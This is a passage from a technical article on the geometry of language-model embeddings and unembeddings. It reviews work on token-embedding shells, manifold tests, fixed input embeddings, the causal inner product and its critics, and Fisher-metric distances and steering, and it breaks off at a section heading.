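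In the comments, leogao drew 10,000 points from a single Gaussian distribution in 1,000 dimensions and shifted every coordinate by 3. The average squared distance from the origin is 1,000 × (9 + 1), so distances from the origin cluster around 100. The average squared distance from the centre is 1,000, so those distances cluster around 32. The single cloud therefore appears to lie in two shells. Another reader, Carl Feynman, added that distances from any other point would also cluster around one value. The post's author accepted the correction and added a note, but the opening summary still describes two shells.

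GPT-J's numbers fit the simpler account. If each embedding is the centroid, which has length 1.718, plus an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it, then each embedding should have length √(1.718² + 1²) ≈ 1.99. The cosine between two typical tokens would be about 0.75, almost all of it due to the shared centroid.

The commenter Dmitry Vaintrob pointed out that high dimensionality does not explain the centroid's distance from the origin. The average of 50,257 random vectors of length 2 would be only about 0.009 from the origin, so the tokens share a large common component, whatever its cause.

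mwatkins also placed invented vectors, which correspond to no token, at chosen distances from the centroid and prompted GPT-J to complete a typical definition of each. At the centroid, the definition was "a person who is not a member of a group". Further out, the definitions involved royalty, holes and small round things, and beyond a distance of about 500 they were mostly about groups again. The post suggests that this might be a primitive ontology, arranged in layers around the centroid, but does not explain it.

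Two further results count against that interpretation. When the prompt began "According to the dictionary" instead, the definitions near the centroid became "to be" or "to become". When the original prompt contained no word to define, GPT-J still produced "A person who is a member of a group." The group theme therefore looks like GPT-J's default answer to one prompt when the vector contains little usable information.

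Joseph Miller, another commenter, objected that the analysis ignored normalisation. An invented vector at distance *r* from the centroid, in a random direction, has a cosine with the centroid of about 1.718/√(1.718² + *r*²). This is 0.96 at a distance of 0.5, 0.86 at 1, 0.32 at 5 and 0.003 at 500. Normalisation removes the vector's length, so moving away from the centroid mainly reduces the component that all real tokens share. Beyond a few hundred units, moving further hardly changes the first layer's input. This may explain why the definitions depended on distance from the centroid, but not their themes.

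Other results in the post are evidence that positions close to a real token matter. An earlier experiment found 26 directions, one for each letter, that identified a token's first letter with 98 percent success, so the embeddings contain some information about spelling. When mwatkins pushed the embedding of "hatred" away from the direction for H, GPT-J still defined it as a strong feeling of dislike up to a scale of 10. At a scale of 40, the definition was "a person who is not a member of a particular group". Definitions decayed in the same way when tokens were pushed in random directions. GPT-J evidently treats a whole region around an embedding as the same word.

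A token's frequency also seems to affect its position in the input matrix. The tokens closest to GPT-J's centroid included some, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", that were very rare in the training data. The usual explanation is that training barely moved them from their random starting points, but something must also have shifted all the tokens together, because random vectors around the origin would not otherwise gather near the centroid, 1.7 away.

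### Whether token embeddings form a smooth surface

Many methods for analysing data assume that the points lie near a manifold, a space that looks flat up close, like the surface of the Earth. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, NeurIPS 2025) presents a statistical test of this assumption for token embeddings.

The test counts how many tokens lie within a given distance of a chosen token as that distance grows. Doubling the distance multiplies the count by 4 on a flat sheet and by 8 in a solid volume, so the slope of count against distance on logarithmic axes is the dimension. On a manifold, the slope near a token should stay constant up to a distance that depends on how sharply the manifold curves. A significant change of slope within that distance is evidence against a manifold.

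Robinson and colleagues also test a looser hypothesis, called a fibre bundle, which allows different dimensions at small and large scales. On a narrow strip of paper, for example, the number of points inside a growing circle increases as it would in a plane until the circle reaches the edges, and then as it would along a line. Under this hypothesis, the slope can fall with distance but cannot rise.

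| Model | Tokens | Reject the manifold | Reject the fibre bundle (small scale, large scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12, 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0, 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1, 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0, 0 |

The test rejects the manifold hypothesis for only about one token in a thousand. This doesn't show that the other neighbourhoods are smooth, because failing to reject a hypothesis does not confirm it. And a single genuine break would disprove the hypothesis for the whole set. Robinson and colleagues add that the estimated dimension varies widely from token to token, while a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. In GPT-2, a quarter of the small-scale estimates are 20 or lower and a quarter are 531 or higher.

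The evidence that some irregular tokens exist is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of them. The test used a significance threshold of 0.001, so without a correction for the number of tokens, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections in GPT-2 and 32 in Llemma. Robinson and colleagues report that their p-values account for multiple testing. Even without that correction, the smallest p-values are too small to dismiss, with GPT-2's smallest at about 3 in 100 million.

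Llemma and Mistral have the same set of tokens, but different tokens are irregular in each model. The researchers attribute this to training, but the lists of irregular tokens would also differ if many of the rejections were due to chance.

Some of the conclusions depend on the choice of metric. The test begins with the Euclidean distance between every pair of embeddings, so rotation cannot affect it. A general linear change would turn the balls around each token into ellipsoids, which contain different tokens, so the p-values and the list of irregular tokens could change. How sharply a surface curves also depends on the metric, and Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a rejection could mean high curvature instead of a true break. But an invertible linear change would not affect whether an underlying space is a manifold or how many dimensions it has. Normalisation, however, merges vectors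 that point the same way. The test used raw embeddings, so a break in them may not exist in the vectors the first layer receives.

The paper predicts that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable answers. The prediction rests on a theorem about generic transformers whose token space has few enough dimensions. At small scales, the median dimension estimates satisfy the theorem's conditions for Mistral and Pythia but not for GPT-2 and Llemma. The paper leaves an experimental test to future work.

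### Models that never learn their token embeddings

If a model's knowledge of words were stored in the positions of its token embeddings, the model should do badly when those positions carry no meaning. Bochkov (2025) tested this in *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* by drawing each token as a small picture of its characters. He reduced the pixels to 1,024 numbers, scaled the result to length 1 and kept it fixed while the rest of the model learned. In the resulting space, tokens cluster by how many characters they have.

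In the largest model, which had 500 million parameters, the training loss followed nearly the same curve with fixed pictures of characters as with ordinary learned embeddings. A model with pictures of random noise also learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly. Pictures of characters may speed up learning because some words that look alike, such as "cat" and "cats", also have related meanings.

Bochkov also claims that fixed embeddings improve reasoning, based on one such model scoring 22.29 on MMLU while its counterpart with learned embeddings scored 11.37. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25. Neither result is evidence of reasoning, and a score as low as 11 suggests a problem with how the model answered or how its answers were scored.

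Learned embeddings did clearly better in a larger experiment. In *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, Bochkov (2026) numbered 49,152 tokens, wrote each number as 16 binary digits and repeated the digits 128 times to make a vector of 2,048 coordinates. He trained five models with about 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters, once each, on 100 billion tokens. HellaSwag and PIQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense, on which guessing scores 25 and 50. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage.

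| Token embeddings | HellaSwag | PIQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 57.79 | 72.69 | 47.72 |
| Binary codes | 52.40 | 70.51 | 42.75 |
| Recoded binary codes | 51.44 | 71.16 | 42.29 |
| Binary codes, one more layer | 52.85 | 70.46 | 42.85 |
| Binary codes, equal lengths | 53.34 | 71.49 | 44.52 |

The recoded version changes which tokens share digits, and so which are close together, but no score in the table changed by more than a point. When positions carry no learned meaning, it seems to matter little which tokens are neighbours. The learned embeddings were still 3 to 5 points ahead on LAMBADA. The extra layer added back about two-thirds of the parameters that the fixed codes had removed, but it did not eliminate this difference.

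Comparing the original model with the equal-length version tests the effect of embedding length. Rescaling shortened the embedding of a token with eight ones in its code from 32 to about 0.9 without changing its direction, so the first layer received essentially the same input in both models. The rescaled model still did better on LAMBADA, both halfway through training and at the end. This is consistent with layers having more difficulty changing the direction of long embeddings, but each version was trained only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

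In a smaller experiment with three runs of each kind, binary codes gave a perplexity of 2.36 and learned embeddings 2.44. Runs of the same kind differed by almost 5 percent, so this difference does not show that either is better.

Most of what these models represent about a word must be built after the input. A matrix applied to a binary code only adds a fixed contribution for each digit that is one, so producing an independent response for every token requires the nonlinear layers. But all five models also learned a separate unembedding of 2,048 numbers for each token. The experiment shows that a model can work without learned meaning in its input vectors, but it doesn't show how much of that meaning is in the layers and how much is in the unembeddings.

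*The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the token vectors of ordinary prompts with those of shuffled ones, layer by layer. The vectors tend to spread over more dimensions in prompts that the model predicts badly.

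## An inner product built from concepts that vary independently

The ordinary dot product gives every direction the same weight, whether or not it relates to meaning. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2024) instead proposed an inner product that makes the directions of two concepts perpendicular if the concepts can vary independently, as a person's sex and a text's language can.

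### Concepts as pairs of words

Park and colleagues define a concept as anything about the output that can change while everything else stays the same. They specify each concept by pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen" for male⇒female. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because the output cannot switch to both French and Russian at once.

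A concept has a linear representation if the difference between the two unembedding vectors points in the same direction for every pair of words that differ in that concept, though its length may vary. For example, the step from "king" to "queen" is then parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". The dot product of the "king" to "queen" step with the model's final vector is the logarithm of the odds of "queen" against "king", so the final vector's component along the concept's direction shows which side of the concept the model makes more probable.

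The vector that changes a concept in a model's output can differ from the concept's direction in the unembeddings. Suppose a toy vocabulary has the unembeddings (0, 0) for "king", (2, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "roi" and (3, 1) for "reine". The male⇒female direction is (2, 0), the English⇒French direction is (1, 1), and their ordinary cosine is 0.71. Adding (2, 0) to the final vector raises the logit of "queen" by 4 relative to "king", but it also raises that of "roi" by 2. Adding (2, −2) still raises "queen" by 4 but leaves "roi" unchanged relative to "king". A vector that researchers add to change a model's output is called a steering vector, and the right one for male⇒female here is (2, −2).

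### From uncorrelated concepts to an inverse covariance

Any inner product on the unembeddings has the form ⟨*g*, *h*⟩ = *g*ᵀ*Mh*, where *M* is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive length. For the ordinary dot product, *M* is the identity matrix. An inner product is causal if it makes every two causally separable concepts perpendicular. With such an *M*, the vector *Mg* steers the concept whose direction is *g*, because the dot product of *Mg* with *g* is positive and its dot product with the direction of any concept separable from that one is zero.

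Finding *M* directly would take reliable directions for thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that separable concepts are statistically independent across the vocabulary. Learning that a random token is French, for example, should not help anyone guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. They draw tokens uniformly from the vocabulary because the two could well be correlated in ordinary text. The derivation needs only zero correlation:

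1. Let the columns of *G* be the directions of *d* mutually separable concepts, each scaled to length 1 under *M*. They are perpendicular, so *G*ᵀ*MG* = *I* and *M* = (*GG*ᵀ)⁻¹.
2. The dot products of a random token's unembedding *γ* with the steering vectors are *G*ᵀ*Mγ*. If these are uncorrelated, their covariance matrix is diagonal. Call it *D*⁻¹.
3. Substituting for *M* gives Cov(*γ*) = *GD*⁻¹*G*ᵀ.
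4. If *D* is the identity, Cov(*γ*) = *GG*ᵀ, so *M* = Cov(*γ*)⁻¹.

The fourth step is a choice, because the assumption leaves all *d* diagonal entries of *D* free. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for fixing them. Setting them to 1 gives every concept the same variance across the vocabulary. The *d* concepts are perpendicular under any choice, but other angles depend on it. For example, if two concepts lie along the axes, the cosine between (1, 1) and (1, 0) is 0.71 when both axes have equal weight, and 0.95 when *M* gives the first axis nine times the weight of the second.

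In the toy vocabulary, the covariance matrix has rows (1.25, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 5). Under the inner product defined by this inverse, male⇒female and English⇒French are perpendicular, and multiplying (2, 0) by the inverse gives the steering vector (2, −2). If the vocabulary lacks "reine", the independence assumption fails because no French word is female. The same calculation on the remaining three tokens gives a cosine of 0.5 between the two directions.

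### Which changes of coordinates it survives

The causal inner product is the ordinary dot product after whitening. Like other whitened quantities, it therefore keeps its value when an invertible matrix *A* multiplies every unembedding:

(*Ag*)ᵀ (*A* Cov(*γ*) *A*ᵀ)⁻¹ (*Ah*) = *g*ᵀ Cov(*γ*)⁻¹ *h*

The causal inner product is unchanged by any invertible change of coordinates, while the ordinary dot product is unchanged only by rotations. But other inner products are equally invariant. For example, weighting each token by its frequency in text would give one based on a different covariance matrix. And in an RMSNorm model with folded gains, the architecture already fixes the ordinary angles between unembeddings once we subtract their average. So the reason to prefer the causal inner product has to be that it fits concepts better.

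### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2 7B, which has 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. They used 22 relations from a standard set of analogies, such as noun⇒plural and country⇒capital, along with four pairs of languages and a contrast between common and rare synonyms. Each concept had 4 to 63 word pairs. Every word had to be a single token, so they excluded words such as "princess", which the model splits into "prin" and "cess".

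They first computed each concept's direction from all but one of its pairs and checked whether the remaining pair pointed the same way. For nearly all the concepts, the held-out pairs aligned with the direction much better than random word pairs did. The clear exception was thing⇒part, as in "bus" and "seats".

Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular. The exceptions formed blocks of related concepts, including one for the ten verb relations and another for the four language pairs. Capitalisation also overlapped with the language pairs other than French⇒Spanish, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns.

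On LLaMA-2, the ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular, which was better than expected. Park and colleagues suggest that something in training may favour unembeddings with roughly equal variance in all directions. The causal inner product still improved on the dot product in some cases. The common⇒rare direction had high ordinary cosines with many unrelated concepts, and the causal inner product made these much smaller. English⇒French had low ordinary cosines with the other language pairs, but high causal ones with the two pairs that start from French. On Gemma 2B, only the causal inner product reflected the relations between concepts.

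Some of the blocks may come from reused words. French words are the end point of English⇒French and the starting point of French⇒German. If the two concepts used the same French words, their directions would have a cosine of about −0.5 even if every token had a random unembedding. The held-out pairs are stronger evidence, because with random unembeddings, a new pair would not line up with the others.

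To test steering, Park and colleagues multiplied concept directions by the inverse covariance and added the results to the model's final vector in 15 contexts where "king" was the most likely next word. The male⇒female vector raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" but left the odds of "King" relative to "king" unchanged. After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely word when the vector was added at a strength of 0.2, and by 0.4 "king" was no longer in the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the most likely word at 0.4 was "woman", with "queen" second.

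Adding a vector at this point changes the log-odds of two tokens by its dot product with their unembedding difference, whatever the context. The 15 contexts therefore repeat one test of the unembedding matrix, and the layers that produce the final vector are not tested. Park and colleagues also checked that the values of separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. This isn't independent evidence either, because with *M* = Cov(*γ*)⁻¹, the covariance of two concepts' values is *g*ᵀ Cov(*γ*)⁻¹ *h*, which is the inner product itself.

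### Animals, mammals and right angles

Many concepts don't come in word pairs. For example, "dog" names an animal, but no matching word differs only in not naming one. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the method by giving each category a vector. Ideally, every animal word has the same dot product with the "animal" vector, and every other word has a dot product of zero with it.

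This leads to a prediction about hierarchies. Using the "animal" vector to make the model more likely to produce an animal word should not change the odds of a mammal against a bird. If it did, the vector would represent more than "animal". The "animal" vector should therefore be perpendicular to the difference between the "mammal" and "bird" vectors, and also to the difference between "mammal" and "animal". Alternatives such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile form a polytope, a shape with one corner for each.

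Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They used 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They whitened the unembeddings and estimated each category's vector from 70 percent of its words, holding out the rest. On a scale where words in the category should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, the held-out words also scored close to 0.

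They also added the vector for a contrast between two broad categories and measured the change in log-odds for that contrast and for a narrower one within one of the categories. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over word pairs.

| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Narrower contrast | Change in the narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
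| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The narrower contrasts hardly changed on average. But for individual pairs, a shift of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by 3 or more, so the vectors isolate the broad concept only approximately.

### Nonsense categories with the same geometry

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (ICLR 2025), Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues objected that the right angles and polytopes would appear in almost any high-dimensional space. They ran the hierarchy paper's code on two new sets of categories, one made up of emotions, such as joy and sadness, and the other of arbitrary word lists. In an earlier version of the objection, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, one list begins with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly",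 "cactus" and "submarine".

The nonsense categories produced right angles and polytopes much like those of the animals. Joy and sadness also appeared perpendicular, although Golechha and colleagues expected opposites to point in opposite directions. Random, untrained unembeddings produced the same patterns after whitening.

Their theoretical argument starts with a model that has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening can then make all the token vectors perpendicular, and any invented hierarchy fits. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are perpendicular token vectors of length 1, and someone puts the three tokens in one category. The category's vector is (*a* + *b* + *c*)/3, which has a dot product of 1/3 with each member and 0 with every other token. A subcategory containing only the first token has the vector *a*. Even if the three words have nothing in common, the category's vector is perpendicular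 to the difference between the subcategory's vector and its own, because the dot product is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The toy vocabulary without "reine" shows the same effect. Whitening turns any three points in a plane into an equilateral triangle, unless they lie on one line, so any three words would have given the cosine of 0.5.

Real models have many more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all the tokens perpendicular. But Golechha and colleagues point out that random directions are nearly perpendicular anyway, with cosines that have a standard deviation of about 0.022 in Gemma 2B's 2,048 dimensions. A polytope is even easier to get, because any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron.

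The objection also weakens the evidence from LLaMA-2. Most pairs of its 27 concept directions would be nearly perpendicular even if the directions were random, so only the exceptions and the held-out word pairs provide much evidence about the model.

### The authors' reply and the shuffled controls

Park replied that the plot of joy and sadness was made without estimating a vector for joy. Using the critics' word lists, he found a cosine of 0.22 between the two vectors, about ten times the standard deviation for random directions. The hierarchy paper predicts a positive value, because both vectors should contain a shared component for "emotion". The difference between the vectors represents the opposition between joy and sadness, and is also what someone would add to steer a model from sadness to joy.

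Park agreed that the first version of the paper lacked sufficient baselines, and described the new ones. The first new baseline gave each category, with vector *c*, a random parent, with vector *p*. The right angle between *p* and the difference *c* − *p* then disappeared. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that high dimensionality alone produces the right angle. If *p* and *c* are unrelated vectors of equal length at right angles, the cosine between *p* and *c* − *p* is −0.71, not 0.

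The second baseline shuffled the unembeddings but kept the category lists, so that "mammal" became a random subset of a random "animal" list. The vectors were still at right angles, which supports Golechha and colleagues. The right angles came from using the same words to estimate both vectors, as in the example with *a*, *b* and *c*.

The last baseline removed that overlap by sampling 70 percent of each category's words separately, so about 30 percent of the words used for "mammal" were missing from the sample for "animal". In the shuffled vocabulary, the missing words had almost no component along the "animal" vector, and the cosines fell to around −0.2. With the real unembeddings, the cosines stayed near 0, because animals that had not contributed to the "animal" vector still had the expected component along it.

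The remaining result, then, is that the vectors generalise to new words, which the held-out scores had already shown more directly. This is good evidence that categories have directions, but not evidence for the inverse covariance in particular. Any linear function that scores animals at 1 and everything else at 0 has an equivalent after any invertible linear change of the space. Testing the inner product itself requires comparing it with one that stretches the space just as unequally, but along the wrong directions.

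### A comparison with random directions in 17 models

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, made this comparison for carrying a concept from one language to another. They computed the concept's direction in the first language, whitened it with the covariance of that language's unembeddings, and applied the rotation that best aligned the two languages. They then undid the whitening with the second language's covariance and measured the cosine between the result and the direction computed directly in the second language. For the control, they stretched the space by the same amounts but in random directions.

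Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with the covariance's real directions beat plain rotation in 50.3 percent of cases, and whitening with random directions did so in 51.0 percent. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.95), so the real directions gave no measurable benefit over random ones.

This counts against one use of the causal inner product, but it is a weak test of the original claim. Both kinds of whitening changed the average cosine by only about 0.001, so there was hardly any benefit that the choice of directions could explain. Acharya and colleagues also used a variant that does not subtract the mean and adds 0.1 times the identity matrix to the covariance, which makes the inner product more like the ordinary one. Applying the same control to the 27 concepts would be more informative. If random directions of stretching separated common⇒rare from unrelated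 concepts equally well, the improvement on LLaMA-2 would not come from the covariance of its vocabulary.

Another of their findings fits the original theory better. Differences between unembeddings lay mostly in directions where the vocabulary varies a lot, while concept directions from the models' final-layer activations lay mostly where it varies little. Multiplying a vector by the inverse covariance shrinks its components in high-variance directions and enlarges those in low-variance directions, so the theory predicts a shift like this. A direct test would multiply each unembedding difference by the inverse covariance and compare the result with the direction from the activations.

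*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) also applies the causal inner product to multilingual models. It estimates concept directions from word pairs in two languages, measures the angles between these directions, and tests whether they separate natural text, a result that high dimensionality does not guarantee.

### What whitening adds and removes

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) offers practical evidence for whitening. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Trained on whitened unembeddings, it found directions that matched recognisable groups of words. Without whitening, the researchers could see no coherent meaning in the directions. This supports whitening the unembeddings before using this method, but the reason may simply be that a learning algorithm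 works better when no direction has a much larger variance than the rest.

Whitening also removes information about how much each direction contributes to the vectors' length. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) found that in image models, the leading directions carried 66 to 69 percent of the average squared length. After whitening, any *k* of *d* directions carry exactly *k*/*d* of it, so CLIP's 95 leading directions out of 768 carry about 12 percent.

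Those differences in variance may reflect meaning. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) starts from the observation that words close together in WordNet occur together more often in text. If co-occurrence falls off with distance in the hierarchy in certain ways, the directions of greatest variance separate broad categories, and directions with less variance separate progressively finer ones. The researchers found this pattern in word2vec and in Gemma 2B's unembeddings. They conclude that the hierarchical geometry is real but doesn't require concepts to be exactly perpendicular. Whitening would keep these directions but erase their order from broad to fine.

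The method also covers only the output end of the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method cannot handle names of more than one token, such as "Babe Ruth" in the category "baseball player". That paper looks for hierarchies in the intermediate layers instead.

### An inner product for a model's internal vectors

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, propose an inner product for the internal layers that needs no word pairs. They treat each internal vector as a sum of at most *K* directions, called atoms, from a long list. The list can contain more atoms than the space has dimensions, in which case they cannot all be perpendicular. The causal inner product allows at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular concepts in LLaMA-2 7B.

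The atoms only have to be distinguishable. Suppose the atoms in two dimensions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The vector (1, 1) is the sum of the first two, but it is also 1.41 times the third, so the vector alone doesn't determine which atoms produced it. Hu and colleagues prove that this ambiguity cannot arise if the inner product of every two atoms, ignoring its sign, is below 1/(2*K* − 1). For *K* = 2 the limit is 1/3, and the third atom's inner product with each of the other two is 0.71, which exceeds it.

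They measure this overlap with the "atomic inner product", *a*ᵀ*S̃b*, where the matrix *S̃* is computed from the model's internal vectors. Like the causal inner product, it replaces the ordinary dot product with an inner product fitted to data. For its value to be the same in every equivalent copy of a model, *S̃* would have to change with the coordinates as the inverse covariance does.

Hu and colleagues score a set of atoms on fidelity, which is how well it reconstructs the vectors, and stability, which is how far it meets the limit on overlap. The coordinate axes have high fidelity but low stability. The table gives both scores, with 100 as the ideal, for three kinds of sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma 2 2B's internal vectors for Wikipedia text. TopK uses a fixed number of atoms, here 50, while the other two use any atom whose response passes a learned threshold. BiJumpReLU also allows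 negative responses.

| Sparse autoencoder | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 88.7 | 39.3 |
| JumpReLU | 94.9 | 98.4 |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3 | 99.8 |

The objection about high dimensions is weaker here when *K* is large. For *K* = 50 the limit is about 0.010, while the ordinary cosines of random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions have a standard deviation of 0.021, so random directions would often fail. But the limit is looser for a method that uses fewer atoms at a time, so a high stability score can reflect either well-separated atoms or a small *K*. Hu and colleagues also report that more stable atoms tend to have clearer and more consistent meanings, a comparison that does not depend on the geometry alone.

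## Measuring distance by the change in the model's predictions

The causal inner product gives a vector the same length in every context. We can also measure distance by comparing the model's predictions. Two hidden vectors are then close if they lead to similar probabilities for the next token, even if the Euclidean distance between them is large. Equivalent copies of a model make the same predictions, so these distances are the same in every copy.

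### From probabilities to a squared length

The usual measure of the difference between two predictions *P* and *Q* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(*P*, *Q*) = sum over tokens *y* of *P*(*y*) log(*P*(*y*)/*Q*(*y*))

The KL divergence is zero when the predictions are equal and positive otherwise, but its value depends on their order. If *P* gives two tokens 50 percent each and *Q* gives them 90 and 10 percent, KL(*P*, *Q*) is 0.51 and KL(*Q*, *P*) is 0.37. For small changes, the two orders give almost the same value, which is approximately half of the squared length defined by the Fisher information metric.

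The metric has a simple form at the softmax layer. If *h* is the final hidden vector and *w*ᵧ is the unembedding of token *y*, the log probability of *y* is *w*ᵧᵀ*h* − *A*(*h*), where *A*(*h*) is the logarithm of the softmax denominator.

1. Suppose a small step *δ* changes *h* to *h* + *δ*. Putting the log probabilities into the definition gives a KL divergence of *A*(*h* + *δ*) − *A*(*h*) − *w̄*ᵀ*δ*, where *w̄* is the average unembedding, weighted by the predicted probabilities.
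2. The gradient of *A* is also *w̄*, so the parts proportional to *δ* cancel.
3. The largest remaining part is ½*δ*ᵀ*Hδ*, where *H* contains the second derivatives of *A*. Differentiating *w̄* shows that *H* is the average of *ww*ᵀ minus *w̄w̄*ᵀ. This is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings under the predicted probabilities.

Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, derives the same matrix from the gradients of the log probabilities.

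The step *δ* changes each token's logit by *w*ᵧᵀ*δ*, and the squared length *δ*ᵀ*Hδ* is the variance of these changes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If every logit rises by the same amount, the variance is zero, and the predictions stay the same because softmax cancels the change.

If we apply an invertible linear map to the hidden vectors and undo it in the unembeddings, every *w*ᵧᵀ*δ* stays the same, so the squared length does too. Adding the same vector to every unembedding doesn't change the squared length either, because a covariance doesn't depend on the mean.

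### The same step in different places

Suppose a model has three tokens, "Paris", "Berlin" and "the", with unembeddings (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). A step of size *s* along the second axis raises the logit of "the" by *s* and doesn't change the other two. At the hidden vector (0, 0), "the" has a probability of 1/3, so the step's squared length, which is the variance of the logit changes, is 1/3 × 2/3 × *s*², or (2/9)*s*². At (0, −5), "the" has a probability of 0.34 percent, and the same step has a squared length of about 0.003*s*².

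| Hidden vector | "Paris", "Berlin", "the" (percent) | Squared length along the first axis | Squared length along the second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 0.67*s*² | 0.22*s*² |
| (0, −5) | 49.8, 49.8, 0.3 | 1.00*s*² | 0.003*s*² |
| (0, 5) | 0.7, 0.7, 98.7 | 0.013*s*² | 0.013*s*² |

The squared length of the step along the second axis is about 66 times as large at (0, 0) as at (0, −5). At (0, 5), where the model is almost certain of "the", small steps in every direction are short by this measure.

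The formula is a good approximation for small steps. With *s* = 0.3, the exact KL divergence for the step from (0, 0) is 0.0103, and half the squared length is 0.0100.

Adding up small steps along the shortest path between two predictions gives the Fisher–Rao distance. It equals twice the angle whose cosine is the sum over tokens of √(*P*(*y*)*Q*(*y*)). In the example, the distance from (0, 0) to (0, −5) is about 1.1, but the distance from (0, −5) to (0, −10) is only about 0.11, because "the" is already unlikely at (0, −5). *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) also supports this choice of distance with a theorem by Chentsov, which shows that, apart from overall scale, the Fisher–Rao metric is the only one on probability distributions that stays the same under all transformations that preserve statistical information.

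### Two kinds of straight line

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) compares two natural definitions of the midpoint of two hidden vectors. The primal midpoint is the ordinary average of the two vectors. The dual midpoint is the hidden vector whose average unembedding *w̄* is halfway between those of the two originals.

In the three-token model, suppose one context has the hidden vector (4, 2), which favours "Paris", and another has (−4, 2), which favours "Berlin".

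| | Hidden vector | "Paris" | "Berlin" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First context | (4, 2) | 88.1% | 0.0% | 11.9% |
| Second context | (−4, 2) | 0.0% | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| Primal midpoint | (0, 2) | 10.7% | 10.7% | 78.7% |
| Dual midpoint | (0, −1.31) | 44.0% | 44.0% | 11.9% |

The primal midpoint averages the logits, so a token needs support from both contexts to remain likely. Park and colleagues compare this to a logical AND. The dual midpoint averages the probabilities, which is more like an OR. A real model has far more tokens than dimensions, so usually no hidden vector gives the exact average of two predictions. In that case, the dual midpoint is the vector whose prediction *Q* minimizes the average of KL(*P*, *Q*) over the two original predictions *P*.

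The same difference appeared in Gemma-3-4B, a language model, and in MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with images. In Gemma, the primal midpoint between a context where the model predicts "Paris" and one where it predicts "Berlin" favoured shared continuations such as "the" and "called". In MetaCLIP-2, the primal midpoint between the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog" gave a picture of a black-and-white dog a much higher probability than either caption did.

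So even when both endpoints have a clear meaning, the meaning of the point halfway between them depends on which quantity we average.

### Why adding a probe to an activation mixes types

To find a concept in a model, researchers often train a linear probe, a vector *β* whose dot product with the hidden vector gives the log-odds that the concept is present, apart from a constant. They may then use *β* itself as the steering vector. Park and colleagues call this Euclidean steering and point out that it mixes two types of vector. A probe acts on hidden vectors through dot products, as an unembedding does, so it is the same type of vector as an unembedding.

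Suppose the hidden vector is (0, 0) and the probe is (1, 1), so their sum is (1, 1). Multiplying the second coordinate of every hidden vector by 3, and dividing the second coordinate of every unembedding and probe by 3, gives a stretched copy of the model that makes the same predictions. In this copy, the sum is (1, 1/3), but the vector that corresponds to (1, 1) is (1, 3). Adding the probe therefore leads to different predictions in the original and the copy.

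This cannot happen if the copies differ only by a rotation. The final vectors of two RMSNorm models with folded gains differ only by a rotation under the conditions described earlier. In that case, *β* is a well-defined direction among hidden vectors, but its ordinary length still doesn't measure how much the predictions change.

### Steering in the dual coordinates

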